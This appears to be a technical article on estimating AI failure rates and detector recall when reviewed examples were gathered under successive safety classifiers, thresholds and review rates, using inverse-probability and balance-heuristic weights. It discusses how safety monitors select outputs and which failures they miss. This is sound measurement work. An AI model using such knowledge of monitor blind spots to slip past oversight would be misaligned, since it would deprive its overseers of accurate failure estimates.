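# Pooling AI failure data collected under successive detector versions and thresholds

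## How one dataset comes to hold several selection rules

Pooling AI failure data means combining reviewed examples of an AI system's bad behaviour that a developer collected at different times and with different detection software, in order to estimate, for instance, how often the system fails or what share of its failures a new detector would catch. Survey statisticians solved the basic problem decades ago, but the way AI failure data is collected makes it awkward to handle. Software chooses most of the examples that people review, and developers replace or adjust that software, sometimes within weeks, while the dataset keeps growing.

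### From output to label

An *output* here is one response or transcript from the AI model under study. A *failure* is an output that a reviewer labels as the bad behaviour being studied, such as help with a cyberattack. Failures tend to be rare. If one output in a hundred is a failure, a reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs picked at random finds about ten.

Developers first run a classifier, the *detector*, over every output. It gives each output a score and flags those that score above a chosen *threshold*. In Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the word "unsafe" as opposed to "safe". *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring such classifiers, sets the threshold at 0.5.

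People then usually read only a share of the flagged outputs, because they don't have time to read them all. A careful team also reads a small random sample of the outputs that the detector did not flag. This *random review* is the only way to find out what the detector misses. Routing can also depend on more than a single score threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, gives the example of a system that automatically blocks a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt and sends a lower-confidence request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human review queue. In such a system, an output's chance of reaching a person depends on its topic as well as its score.

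Using a score to guide sampling can greatly increase the share of relevant cases in the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples posts every day to measure how much of what users see breaks the rules. A language model supplies most of the labels, and people check a subsample. When the sampling took a risk score into account, the share of violating posts in the sample rose by a factor of 6.0, 10.8 or 11.4, depending on the policy area, at the same labelling budget.

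In the last step, the developer uses the new labels to retrain the detector and choose the threshold, then continues collecting data with the new settings. The developer keeps the old labels because failures take a lot of work to find. After a year, the dataset holds material selected by several different detectors.

### Published changes of detector and threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on its model Claude Fable 5. When the model launched in June, the classifier blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, to exempt benign uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules and checked that it still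 generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research biology. In Anthropic's own testing, biology queries fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Less than a month later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), another update came with new models, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

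A review sample drawn from the biology queries that Anthropic's classifier blocked in July would have come from a very different set of conversations than one drawn in September. The July set would have been full of questions from people about their lab results. Anthropic's account is about blocking and doesn't describe people reviewing what the classifier catches, so these samples are hypothetical.

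Anthropic also runs more than one detector on the same traffic, and two useful detectors can still disagree about many outputs. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, in use since June, in which Claude appends a short safety assessment to each conversation, including a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. It has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

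The clearest published example of a moved threshold concerns Meta's moderation of user posts. After estimating that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, Meta changed its automated enforcement in the United States. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it switched off some systems that made too many errors, gave other classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Partly because of these changes, Meta acted on less content across a range of policy areas. The prevalence of violating content, meaning its share of what people saw, stayed about the same for most violation types. The larger of two small exceptions was violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. A researcher who had only the removed posts would have seen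 a large drop and might have mistaken it for an improvement in behaviour.

Meta says it also now uses language models to remove posts from the review queue when they are highly confident that the post breaks no rule. This changes which posts people review, even though the enforcement threshold stays the same. Meta is also still replacing its detectors. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to newer AI systems, each of which must consistently beat the existing methods in tests before it takes over.

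### Streams, batches and inclusion probabilities

The *stream* is all the outputs, reviewed or not, that the model produced in a period, and N is its size. A *selection rule* is the combination of detector version, threshold and review rates used to choose which outputs to review. A *batch* is the set of reviewed outputs that the developer collected under one selection rule. Any change to the rule starts a new batch, such as retraining the detector, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, or cutting the review rate for flagged outputs from 50% to 20% in a busy month.

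The *inclusion probability*, written π, is the chance that a selection rule sends a given output to review. For the simple pipeline above it takes two values:

π = the review rate for flagged outputs, if the output's score is above the threshold;
π = the random-review rate, if it is not.

When reviewers pick a fixed number of outputs at random, the inclusion probability π is that number divided by the number of outputs they pick from. For example, Anthropic reviewed a period when its bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats, and a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and that all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts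 chosen at random. The 62 had an inclusion probability of 1, and the red-teaming transcripts, 378 by subtraction, had a probability of 30/378, or about 0.08.

π belongs to the output and the rule together. The same transcript can have a π of 0.5 under one detector and 0.01 under its successor.

### An example with two detectors

Suppose a developer collects data over two periods, each with a stream of 100,000 outputs, using detector A in period 1 and detector B in period 2. In both periods, reviewers read 50% of the outputs the current detector flags and 1% of the rest. To isolate the effect of the selection rules, suppose also that the two streams have the same make-up, each with 1,000 failures, for a true failure rate of 1%.

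The outputs in each stream fall into four groups, depending on whether each detector scores them high, meaning above its threshold. The table gives the size of each group and the number of outputs reviewers read, with the failures among them in brackets. The reviewed counts are averages, and counts from a real batch would vary around them.

| Group | Outputs per period | Failures per period | Review rate, period 1 | Review rate, period 2 | Reviewed, period 1 | Reviewed, period 2 |
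|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1,000 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 500 (200) | 500 (200) |
| Only A high | 4,000 | 100 | 50% | 1% | 2,000 (50) | 40 (1) |
| Only B high | 3,000 | 300 | 1% | 50% | 30 (3) | 1,500 (150) |
| Neither high | 92,000 | 200 | 1% | 1% | 920 (2) | 920 (2) |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | | | 3,450 (255) | 2,960 (353) |

Together, the two batches contain 608 failures in 6,410 reviewed outputs, or 9.5%, which is nine and a half times the true rate. An error of this size is not unusual. At Pinterest, the raw share of violating posts in the score-steered sample would overstate the true share by factors of 6 to 11, the same factors that made the sampling attractive.

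The raw failure rate rises from 7.4% in batch 1 to 11.9% in batch 2 because detector B is better at finding failures. The stream itself has not changed, so charting the batches separately would also be misleading, since the model would appear to be getting worse.

The mix of failures in the pool is also misleading. In each stream, 200 of the 1,000 failures score high on neither detector. These make up a fifth of all failures but only 4 of the 608 in the pool, so a developer who studied the pool to learn how the model misbehaves would rarely see them and would have little reason to suspect they were common.

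### Weighting by one over the inclusion probability

The remedy is to weight each reviewed output by 1/π, where π is its inclusion probability, the chance that it would reach a reviewer. An output with an inclusion probability of 1 in 100 gets a weight of 100 because it stands in for about 100 outputs like it. An output with an even chance of review gets a weight of 2. The standard reference for this estimator, when no item can enter the sample twice, is Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson's 1952 article *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe*.

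The proof that it works takes a few lines. Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is a failure and 0 if it is not. Let Rᵢ be 1 if reviewers read output i and 0 if they do not, so that the chance of Rᵢ = 1 is πᵢ. The estimated number of failures in the stream is

T = Σ Rᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over all N outputs. Unreviewed outputs add nothing to it, because their Rᵢ is 0, so the developer needs labels for the reviewed ones only. Now imagine drawing the review sample again and again under the same rule. The labels yᵢ and the probabilities πᵢ stay fixed, and only Rᵢ varies. Its average is πᵢ × 1 + (1 − πᵢ) × 0 = πᵢ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

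E[T] = Σ πᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ

and Σ yᵢ is the true number of failures. An estimator whose average over repeated draws equals the true value is *unbiased*. Dividing T by N gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

The argument holds only if πᵢ is above zero for every output that could be a failure, since dividing by zero is undefined and the data can't show anything about outputs that had no chance of review. The developer must also know πᵢ, which is a serious problem when a batch comes from an *unrecorded rule*, one whose detector version, threshold or review rates nobody kept. Dobi and colleagues guard against this by storing the sampled items and their weights for every daily run, along with the versions of the model, prompt and policy used to produce the labels.

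The reviews need not be independent of one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values either way, so quotas don't bias the estimate. The detector need not be accurate either. A poor one sends reviewers to the wrong outputs, which makes the estimate noisier but leaves it right on average. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by degrading the risk score while leaving the labels unchanged. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, within the noise of the simulation, while the confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate degradation and by 63% under severe degradation. The data were synthetic and only one score was in force at a time, so the test covers weak detectors but not the mixing of several rules. In production, the Pinterest team computes its estimates with both the old and the new score whenever it refreshes the scoring model. So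 far, the width of the interval has changed modestly and the level of the estimates has not shifted.

In batch 1 of the example, the method gives flagged outputs a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 100. The estimate is 200 × 2 + 50 × 2 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 100 = 1,000 failures. The estimate for batch 2 is 200 × 2 + 1 × 100 + 150 × 2 + 2 × 100, which is also 1,000, so the apparent rise from 7.4% to 11.9% disappears.

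### What people want from the pool

The proof holds when y is any number developers can attach to a reviewed output, not only a failure label, so they can use one pool to answer quite different questions.

The simplest quantity is the failure rate, which platforms usually weight by exposure. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, defines prevalence as the fraction of impressions (single views of a post) that go to a given category of content. In its formula, each sampled post contributes its impressions divided by its sampling probability, and the denominator is the total number of impressions in the logs.

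Developers also want to know a new detector's *recall*, the share of all failures that it flags, preferably before they deploy it. They can estimate it by running the detector on the stored reviewed outputs and dividing the total weight of the failures it flags by the total weight of all failures in that set. In the example, detector B's true recall is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The raw pool gives 553 out of 608, or 91%, which is too high because B selected many of those failures. Batch 1 alone, which was collected entirely under detector A, gives the correct recall when weighted, (200 × 2 + 3 × 100) / 1,000 = 70%. A ratio of two unbiased totals is not exactly unbiased, but its bias shrinks as the sample grows.

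A classifier learns by reducing its average loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The average should be taken over the stream. Outputs that neither detector scores high make up 92% of the stream but only 29% of the raw pool. Failures are nine and a half times as common in the pool as in the stream, so a detector trained on the unweighted pool gives scores that are too high when read as probabilities. Multiplying each example's loss by 1/π corrects the average.

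These calculations weight each output by one divided by its inclusion probability under the rule that collected it, which can be called the *own-rule weight*. To pool several batches, the developer can add up their estimated totals and divide by the combined size of the streams, which gives 2,000 failures in 200,000 outputs, the correct 1%. This estimate is right on average but uses the data inefficiently. In batch 1, three reviewed failures from the group that only B scores high carry a weight of 100 each, so they supply 300 of the 1,000 estimated failures, and one more or one fewer would change that batch's estimate by a tenth. Batch 2 contains 150 failures of the same kind, which a single weight reflecting every rule would take into account but own-rule weights do not.

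## Weighting each output by one rule or by all of them

In the two-detector example, three failures from batch 1 count as much as 150 of the same kind from batch 2 under own-rule weights. The combined weight, which uses every selection rule at once, largely avoids this problem.

### Two estimators of the failure rate

Let s number the batches, so that Nₛ is the stream size for batch s and πₛ(x) is the inclusion probability of output x under its rule. As before, y(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The own-rule estimator corrects each batch with its own rule and then averages the batches in proportion to the size of their streams:

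own-rule estimate = (1 / Σₛ Nₛ) × Σₛ Σ y(x) / πₛ(x)

The inner sum runs over the reviewed outputs x in batch s. The combined estimator uses the same outputs with a different weight:

combined estimate = Σₛ Σ y(x) / D(x), where D(x) = Σₜ Nₜ πₜ(x)

D(x) is the sum of stream size times the inclusion probability of x over all batches, including those x does not belong to. It is the total number of outputs reviewers would have read if every stream had consisted entirely of outputs like x. A reviewed failure therefore gets the same weight, 1/D(x), whichever batch it came from.

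For an output that only detector B scores high, D is 100,000 × 0.01 + 100,000 × 0.5 = 51,000. Reviewers find 153 such failures across the two batches, which gives 153/51,000 = 0.003, or 300 failures per 100,000 outputs. Multiplied by 100,000, the combined weights are 1 for outputs that both detectors score high, 1.96 for outputs that only one scores high, and 50 for the rest. The estimate is 400 × 1 + 51 × 1.96 + 153 × 1.96 + 4 × 50 ≈ 1,000 failures per 100,000 outputs.

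Nₜ is the size of the whole stream, not the number of outputs that people reviewed. It is easy to use the batch sizes by mistake, because those are what the dataset contains.

### Both are right on average

Let p be the underlying failure rate, the chance that a new output is a failure. By the single-batch proof, the own-rule total for batch s is Nₛp on average. Summing these averages over the batches and dividing by Σₛ Nₛ gives p.

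With combined weights, an output x in stream s adds πₛ(x) y(x) / D(x) on average. Suppose the streams have the same make-up, so that an output of any given kind is equally likely to turn up in each of them. Summing over the outputs in all the streams then gives, for each kind of output x,

Σₛ Nₛ πₛ(x) y(x) / D(x) = y(x) × D(x) / D(x) = y(x)

and the average of y(x) over all kinds of output is p.

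The own-rule estimator corrects each batch separately, so it doesn't need to assume that the streams resemble each other. The combined estimator does need that assumption. It also needs πₜ(x) for outputs that rule t did not collect, which usually means running detector B on transcripts from detector A's period and vice versa.

In return, the combined estimator does not need each batch to cover every kind of output. Suppose the developer had done no random review in period 1. Batch 1 would then contain only failures that detector A flags, so its own-rule estimate would be 500, and averaging it with batch 2's estimate would give 750 instead of 1,000. The combined estimate would still be 1,000 on average, because batch 2 could have included the outputs that batch 1 could not. The combined estimator misses only outputs that no rule could select.

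### Why the weight should not depend on the batch

Many other weightings are also right on average. Let vₛ(x) be the weight on a failure x from batch s. By the same argument as before, the estimate is unbiased whenever

Σₛ Nₛ πₛ(x) vₛ(x) = 1

for every x that could be a failure. The own-rule estimator spreads this total of 1 over the batches in proportion to their streams, and the combined estimator spreads it in proportion to Nₛπₛ(x). The choice affects only the *variance*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value.

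If outputs arrive independently of one another, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. Each output in stream s adds vₛ(x) if it is a failure and reaches reviewers, and nothing otherwise. The variance of what one output adds is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so in total

variance = Σₛ Nₛ E[πₛ(x) vₛ(x)² y(x)] − Σₛ Nₛ (E[πₛ(x) vₛ(x) y(x)])²

where E is the average over all outputs in a stream. The second sum is very small when failures are rare, so the first one decides how good a weighting is.

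The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that (Σ aₛbₛ)² is never larger than (Σ aₛ²)(Σ bₛ²), with equality only when b is a fixed multiple of a. For a given failure x, set aₛ = √(Nₛπₛ(x)) and bₛ = √(Nₛπₛ(x)) × vₛ(x). Their products add up to 1 by the condition for unbiasedness, so

1 ≤ D(x) × Σₛ Nₛ πₛ(x) vₛ(x)²

The last factor is the contribution of failure x to the first sum. It is at least 1/D(x), with equality only if vₛ(x) = bₛ/aₛ is the same in every batch. Unbiasedness then requires that common value to be 1/D(x), the combined weight. This holds separately for each kind of failure, so the combined weight minimizes all their contributions at once.

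If the number of outputs in each stream follows a Poisson distribution, as when requests arrive independently at a steady rate, the second sum disappears and the combined weights are exactly the best of this kind.

### The balance heuristic

The combined weight comes from computer graphics. To compute how bright a point on a surface looks, a rendering program must add up the light reaching it from every direction. There are too many directions, so the program samples some at random and divides each contribution by the probability of sampling it. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*, and it is the same correction as 1/π. Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, asked how to combine samples from several such schemes into one estimate.

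Veach's 1997 thesis develops the method in the chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling*, starting with the reflection of a lamp in a glossy surface. A program can sample directions that the surface reflects strongly or directions that point at the lamp. Sampling the lamp gives far better results when the lamp is small and the surface fairly dull, and sampling the surface gives far better results when the lamp is large and the surface highly polished. Because one image can contain both cases, Veach drew samples in both ways and weighted each sample according to where it fell.

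Veach allowed any weights that add up to 1 at every point that matters and that are zero wherever a technique can't produce a sample. His basic strategy, the *balance heuristic*, is

wᵢ(x) = nᵢpᵢ(x) / Σₖ nₖpₖ(x)

where nᵢ is the number of samples from technique i and pᵢ(x) is its probability density, the relative chance that it picks x. A sample from technique i would normally get a weight of 1/(nᵢpᵢ(x)). Multiplying that by wᵢ(x) cancels the part that depends on the technique and leaves 1/Σₖ nₖpₖ(x).

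This applies to reviewed data if each selection rule counts as a sampling technique and each output in its stream counts as one draw. Most outputs are never reviewed, and those draws add zero to the estimate. The number of draws nᵢ becomes Nₛ, and the density pᵢ(x) becomes πₛ(x) times the frequency of x in the stream. That frequency is the same for every rule and also appears in the quantity to estimate, so it cancels, leaving a weight of 1/Σₛ Nₛπₛ(x).

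The thesis also explains why simpler combinations do badly. Giving each technique a fixed share of the total, as the own-rule average does with batches, lets one poor technique spoil the result. Another common method divides the space into regions and uses one technique for each. In the example, the developer would use batch 1 alone to count the failures that only A scores high, and batch 2 alone to count those that only B scores high. If the developer also took the two remaining groups from a single batch, the typical error would be about 147 failures when the true count is 1,000, slightly more than with the own-rule average.

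Veach proved that the balance heuristic is close to the best choice. Sbert, Havran and Szirmay-Kalos (2018), in *Multiple importance sampling revisited*, give the bound as

V(balance) − V(any other) ≤ (1/min nᵢ − 1/Σ nᵢ) × μ²

where V is the variance and μ is the quantity to estimate. In the example μ is 1,000 failures per 100,000 outputs and each stream holds 100,000 outputs, so the right-hand side is 1,000² × (1/100,000 − 1/200,000) = 5. The variance of the combined estimate is about 11,180, which makes the possible loss negligible.

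The guarantee is stronger if the rule for each output is also chosen at random, for example if the developer runs both detectors side by side and randomly sends each output to one of them. The balance heuristic is then exactly optimal. Sbert and Elvira (2019), in *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling*, show that fixing the number of samples per technique in advance gives a variance no higher than choosing the technique at random.

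### What the combined weight gains in the example

The *standard error*, the square root of the variance, is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a single batch, a group with 300 failures per stream and a review rate of 1% gives about three reviewed failures, each with a weight of 100, so it adds about 3 × 100² = 30,000 to the variance. In general, a group adds its number of failures divided by its review rate, or by the sum of its two review rates when the weights are combined.

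| Estimator | Variance | Standard error, on 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 alone | 51,000 | 226 |
| Batch 2 alone | 31,400 | 177 |
| Own-rule average | 20,600 | 144 |
| Precision-weighted average | 19,435 | 139 |
| Combined weights | 11,184 | 106 |

The *precision-weighted* average also corrects each batch with its own rule, but gives more weight to the batch with the lower variance, here 62% to batch 2 and 38% to batch 1. It improves only slightly on the plain average because it uses a single weight per batch, even though batch 1 is the better source for one group of failures and batch 2 for another. The table leaves out the small second sum from the variance formula, which is at most 10 in each row.

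Splitting the variance by group shows where the gain comes from.

| Group | Own-rule average | Combined weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 400 | 400 |
| Only A high | 2,550 | 196 |
| Only B high | 7,650 | 588 |
| Neither high | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 20,600 | 11,184 |

The variance falls from 10,200 to 784 for the two groups on which the detectors disagree. It doesn't change for the other two, because both rules give those outputs the same inclusion probability, which makes the two weightings the same. Combined weights therefore help most when successive detectors differ a lot. If a retrained detector flags nearly the same outputs as before, the own-rule average is almost as good.

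After this correction, nearly 90% of the variance comes from the four failures in the pool that neither detector scores high. Changing the weights can't reduce this variance, but changing the review rates can. Veach argued that the division of samples between techniques matters much less than the weights, but Sbert and colleagues found that his proof was wrong and that the division can make a significant difference.

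Suppose that in period 2 of the example the developer halves the review rate for flagged outputs to 25% and doubles random review to 2%. Reviewers read 40 fewer outputs, and the standard error of the combined estimate falls from 106 to about 92. However, batch 2 contains about 181 failures instead of 353, so a developer who mostly wants examples to study or train on might reasonably decide against this change.

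### Weights below zero

Kondapaneni, Vévoda and colleagues noticed in *Optimal Multiple Importance Sampling* (2019) that Veach's proof of his bound holds only if the weights are never negative, a condition he had not stated. Unbiasedness requires only that the weights add up to 1, so some can be negative. In one of their test problems, with three techniques and one sample from each, the balance heuristic has a variance of about 1.33. By Veach's bound, no weighting should get below about 0.8, but the best weights reach 0.307 when negative values are allowed. In another test problem, the variance falls from 0.158 to 0.0176.

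With the optimal weights, Kondapaneni and colleagues build a mixture of the sampling densities that resembles the function they want to add up, then subtract it from the function. They know the mixture's total exactly, so they need to estimate only the total of the difference. Statisticians call the mixture a *control variate*. The more closely it resembles the function, the more the variance falls, and the variance reaches zero if the function is itself a mixture of the densities.

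When failures are rare, no mixture of the two review rates closely resembles the label, which is 1 for a few scattered outputs and 0 for everything else. In the example, only 40% of the outputs that both detectors score high are failures, as are about 0.2% of those that neither scores high. Solving the equations from Kondapaneni and colleagues for the example gives a variance of about 11,168, compared with 11,179 for combined weights when the second sum is included. This reduction of 11 exceeds the 5 that Veach's bound allows, so the exception applies here too, but it lowers the standard error by less than 0.1 of a failure.

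The optimal weights would also be harder to use. They depend on averages that the developer has to estimate from the same data. The calculation also uses reviewed outputs that turned out not to be failures, so a team that kept only its failures couldn't compute the weights.

### When adding a batch makes the estimate worse

The closest published test of pooling under changing rules comes from recommendation and advertising systems. These log which item they showed, how likely they were to show it and how the user responded, but nothing about the items they didn't show. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) studies how to estimate the performance of a new selection policy from the logs of several older ones. It compares the own-rule, combined and precision-weighted estimators, which it calls naive, balanced and weighted.

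The paper's toy case has two equally likely inputs. For each input, one response earns 10 and the other earns 1. The new policy picks the better response 80% of the time, so its true value is 8.2. The first old policy picked it 20% of the time and the second 90%, and the log contains one record from each. The naive estimator has a variance of 64.27, but dropping the first policy's record reduces it to 4.27. That record usually shows the worse response, but one time in five it shows the better one with a large weight, which adds more variance than averaging two records removes.

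The two improved estimators handle the problem differently. The balanced estimator has a variance of 12.43, much lower than the naive estimator's 64.27 but still higher than using the second record alone. The weighted estimator gives the first record a weight of about 0.02 and the second about 0.98. Its variance is 4.19, slightly lower than discarding the first record. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both always do at least as well as the naive estimator. For the balanced estimator, they apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality twice, once to each sum in the variance, so the result is exact and doesn't depend on failures being rare.

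They then checked the same comparisons on three standard datasets in which each item can carry several labels. Their policies were conditional random fields, classifiers that give an explicit probability for every possible set of labels. They trained the new policy on 35% of the training data, one old policy on 30%, and the other on 2% to 20%. The weaker policy's log ranged from a tenth to nine times the size of the stronger one's.

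When the old policies were very different and the weaker one had contributed relatively few records, dropping the weaker policy's log often lowered the naive estimator's variance. The balanced estimator's advantage over the naive one grew with the difference between the old policies and shrank as the weaker policy supplied more of the data. Of the two improved estimators, the weighted one had lower variance when the old policies were very different, and the balanced one had lower variance when they were similar. Agarwal and colleagues found no theoretical reason to expect either to be better in general.

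### Why rare failures favour combined weights

This uncertainty almost vanishes for rare failures. In the toy case, the second sum in the variance formula is nearly as large as the first. A single record from the second policy has an average square of 71.5, and subtracting the square of the average, 67.2, removes 94% of it and leaves 4.27. The balanced estimator minimises only the first sum, so a method that also accounts for the subtraction can easily have lower variance. For one output in batch 2 of the failure data, the corresponding figures are 0.314 and 0.0001. The subtraction removes about 0.03%, so minimising the first sum practically minimises the variance.

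By Veach's bound, if S streams have equal size and a failure rate of p, any non-negative weighting can reduce the variance by at most a fraction of about (S − 1) × p compared with combined weights. The reduction can be that large only if people review every failure. For two streams and a 1% failure rate, the limit is 1%, and in the example, where people review far fewer failures, it is 0.05%. The bound is much less reassuring when the failure is common, such as a formatting error in 30% of outputs, and the developer has a dozen batches. The precision-weighted average might then be worth computing as well.

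Dropping a batch can't help the combined estimate much either, because adding a batch can only increase D(x), which lowers the first sum or leaves it the same. By contrast, adding a batch can make the own-rule average less precise. Suppose the random-review rate in period 1 had been 0.2% instead of 1%. Batch 1 alone would have a standard error of about 501, batch 2 alone 177, and the own-rule average 266, so a developer using that average would do better to discard the first period. The precision-weighted average would have a standard error of 167 and the combined estimate 134.

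Precision weighting also has a practical weakness, because the developer has to estimate each batch's variance from the batch itself. Agarwal and colleagues found that the estimated weights performed about as well as the ideal ones after a few hundred records. In batch 1, though, 250 of the 255 failures have a weight of 2, and the other five, with a weight of 100, account for nearly all the variance. If reviewers happen to find two of these instead of five, the estimate for batch 1 drops from 1,000 to 700 and its estimated variance from 51,000 to 21,000, so precision weighting gives the batch more weight just when its estimate is too low. If they find eight, the estimate rises to 1,300 and the batch loses weight. With batch 2 at its average, the pooled estimate is about 820 when reviewers find two and 1,084 when they find eight. These average 952 instead of 1,000, so the errors don't cancel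 out. Combined weights depend only on recorded stream sizes, review rates and detector scores, so the labels can't influence them in this way.

### Recall and training loss

The same combined weights work for ratios such as recall, the share of all failures that a detector flags. For detector B, they give a recall of (400 + 300) / 1,000 = 70%, which is the correct value. The standard error is about 7.1 percentage points, compared with 8.3 with own-rule weights. The improvement is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from failures that neither detector scores high.

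The gain from combined weights is much larger when the question is which detector is better. Detector A has a recall of 50%, so the true difference is 20 points. With own-rule weights, the standard error of that difference is about 9.5 points, and the developer could only just tell the two detectors apart. With combined weights, it is about 3.3 points. A failure that both detectors catch, or both miss, adds the same amount to each recall. The difference therefore depends mainly on the failures they disagree about, which are the ones where combined weights help most.

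For training, the developer multiplies the loss by 1/D(x) instead of 1/π, for non-failures as well as failures:

training loss = Σₛ Σ loss(x) / D(x)

Own-rule weights give the same loss on average, but they can weight very similar outputs very differently. Among the outputs that only detector A scores high, the 2,000 that reviewers read in batch 1 each have a weight of 2, and the 40 they read in batch 2 each have a weight of 100. A labelling mistake among the 40 would influence the classifier 50 times as much as one among the 2,000. Combined weights give each of the 2,040 outputs a weight of 1.96.

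Agarwal and colleagues left training to future work. He, Xia and colleagues (2019) took it up for the naive and weighted estimators in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*. They proved an upper limit on how far a trained policy's true loss could exceed its estimated loss. The limit grows with the largest weight in the data and with the mismatch between the old policies and the new one. They then trained neural networks to minimise the estimated loss while keeping the mismatch below a set level, and the networks outperformed earlier methods on three benchmark datasets.

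In a detector's training set, the mismatch corresponds roughly to the sum of the squared weights after scaling them to add up to 1. Switching from own-rule to combined weights lowers that sum by 46% for the failures alone, but by only about 3% for the example's whole pool, because outputs that neither detector scores high make up most of the sum under both weightings. The switch would therefore have little effect on how reliably a classifier trained on the pool learns from ordinary outputs, and a much larger effect on how reliably it learns from the failures.

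## Reducing the variance further with predicted labels

Combined weights don't reduce the variance from outputs that neither detector scores high, which make up nearly 90% of the remaining variance in the two-detector example. So far, the estimate has used only the number of unreviewed outputs, but the developer also has their text, and a model can read all of it. A *predicted label*, m(x), is a model's estimate of the probability that output x is a failure. The model might be a language model acting as a judge or a classifier fitted to earlier reviews.

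### Predicting everywhere and correcting where reviewers looked

The estimator averages the predicted labels over the streams and then adds the prediction errors that reviewers found, each with its combined weight:

estimate = (1/N) Σ m(x) + Σ (y(x) − m(x)) / D(x)

Here N is the total size of all the streams. The first sum runs over all N outputs and the second over the reviewed ones.

Suppose a predictor gives every output in the "neither high" group a 1% chance of failure, nearly five times the true rate. It then predicts 920 failures in that group per 100,000 total outputs. Reviewers read 1,840 of the group's outputs over the two periods and find 4 failures, compared with the 18.4 predicted. Multiplying the difference of 14.4 by the combined weight of 50 gives a correction of 720, and subtracting that from 920 leaves 200, the correct count.

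The proof is the one for combined weights, with y − m in place of y. The correction on average equals the stream average of y − m, so m cancels and leaves the failure rate. This holds however poor the predictor is, as long as the inclusion probabilities are right and the developer did not fit the predictor to the labels that correct it. A predictor that memorised the pool would predict 1 for the 608 reviewed failures and 0 for everything else. Its errors on reviewed outputs would all be zero, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would be 608/200,000, or 0.3% instead of 1%.

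*Cross-fitting* avoids using the same labels to fit the predictor and compute the estimate, without requiring a separate dataset. The developer splits each stream at random into, say, five parts, fits a predictor to the labels in four of them and uses it on the fifth. The developer repeats this for each part and averages the five estimates. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to separate the data double-dipping. In the paper's test on housing prices, double-dipping made confidence intervals too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. It is an easy mistake to make when a detector's score serves as the predicted label, because detector B may have learned from the labels in batch 1.

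Some systems leave out the correction. Xu and colleagues' system at Pinterest uses a labelled sample of all traffic to estimate the share of posts in each score range that belong to a category, then applies those shares to the traffic in every experiment. It covers more than 20 times as many experiment arms as direct labelling on the same labelling budget. In about 300 audits, its 95% interval contained the reference estimate 92% of the time. But in an experiment that filtered out high-scoring posts, its estimates of the fall in prevalence were 27% in one category and 36% in another, compared with 19% and 24% from labelled samples of the experiment's traffic. Some of that gap may be noise. A correction based on labels from each experiment would remove any systematic part, but it would need the labelling that the system was built to avoid.

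### The lowest possible variance

In *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) worked out how precise an estimator of this kind can be. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they wanted to estimate the average reward of a new policy from the logs of several older ones. Their results apply to review data if the action is reviewing or skipping an output, the reward is the label, and the new policy reviews everything.

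In those terms, they considered every estimator of the form

(1/N) Σ [ R hₛ(x) (y(x) − g(x)) + g(x) ]

where the sum runs over all outputs in all streams and R is 1 for a reviewed output and 0 otherwise. The function g can be anything. The weight hₛ can differ between batches, provided that Σₛ Nₛ πₛ(x) hₛ(x) = N for every x, which is the condition for unbiasedness from the previous section. Setting g to zero gives the own-rule, combined and precision-weighted estimators. Setting g = m and hₛ = N/D gives the predicted-label estimator.

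None of these estimators can have a variance below V*/N, where

V* = E[ p(x)(1 − p(x)) / π̄(x) ] + Var[p(x)]

Here p(x) is the true chance that an output like x is a failure, and π̄(x) = D(x)/N is the output's inclusion probability averaged over the streams. The proof splits the variance into three parts. The first comes from the labels, which remain uncertain however much the developer knows about an output. The second comes from errors in g and disappears when g(x) = p(x). The third is chance variation in which outputs arrive, and the choice of weights doesn't affect it. By the same argument as for combined weights, the label part is smallest when hₛ(x) = 1/π̄(x) in every batch.

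The best estimator therefore ignores which batch an output came from, even though the class allows it to use that information, which surprised Kallus and colleagues. This result also answers a question Agarwal and colleagues left open, whether to prefer combined or precision weights. An estimator with combined weights and the right predictions is at least as good as either.

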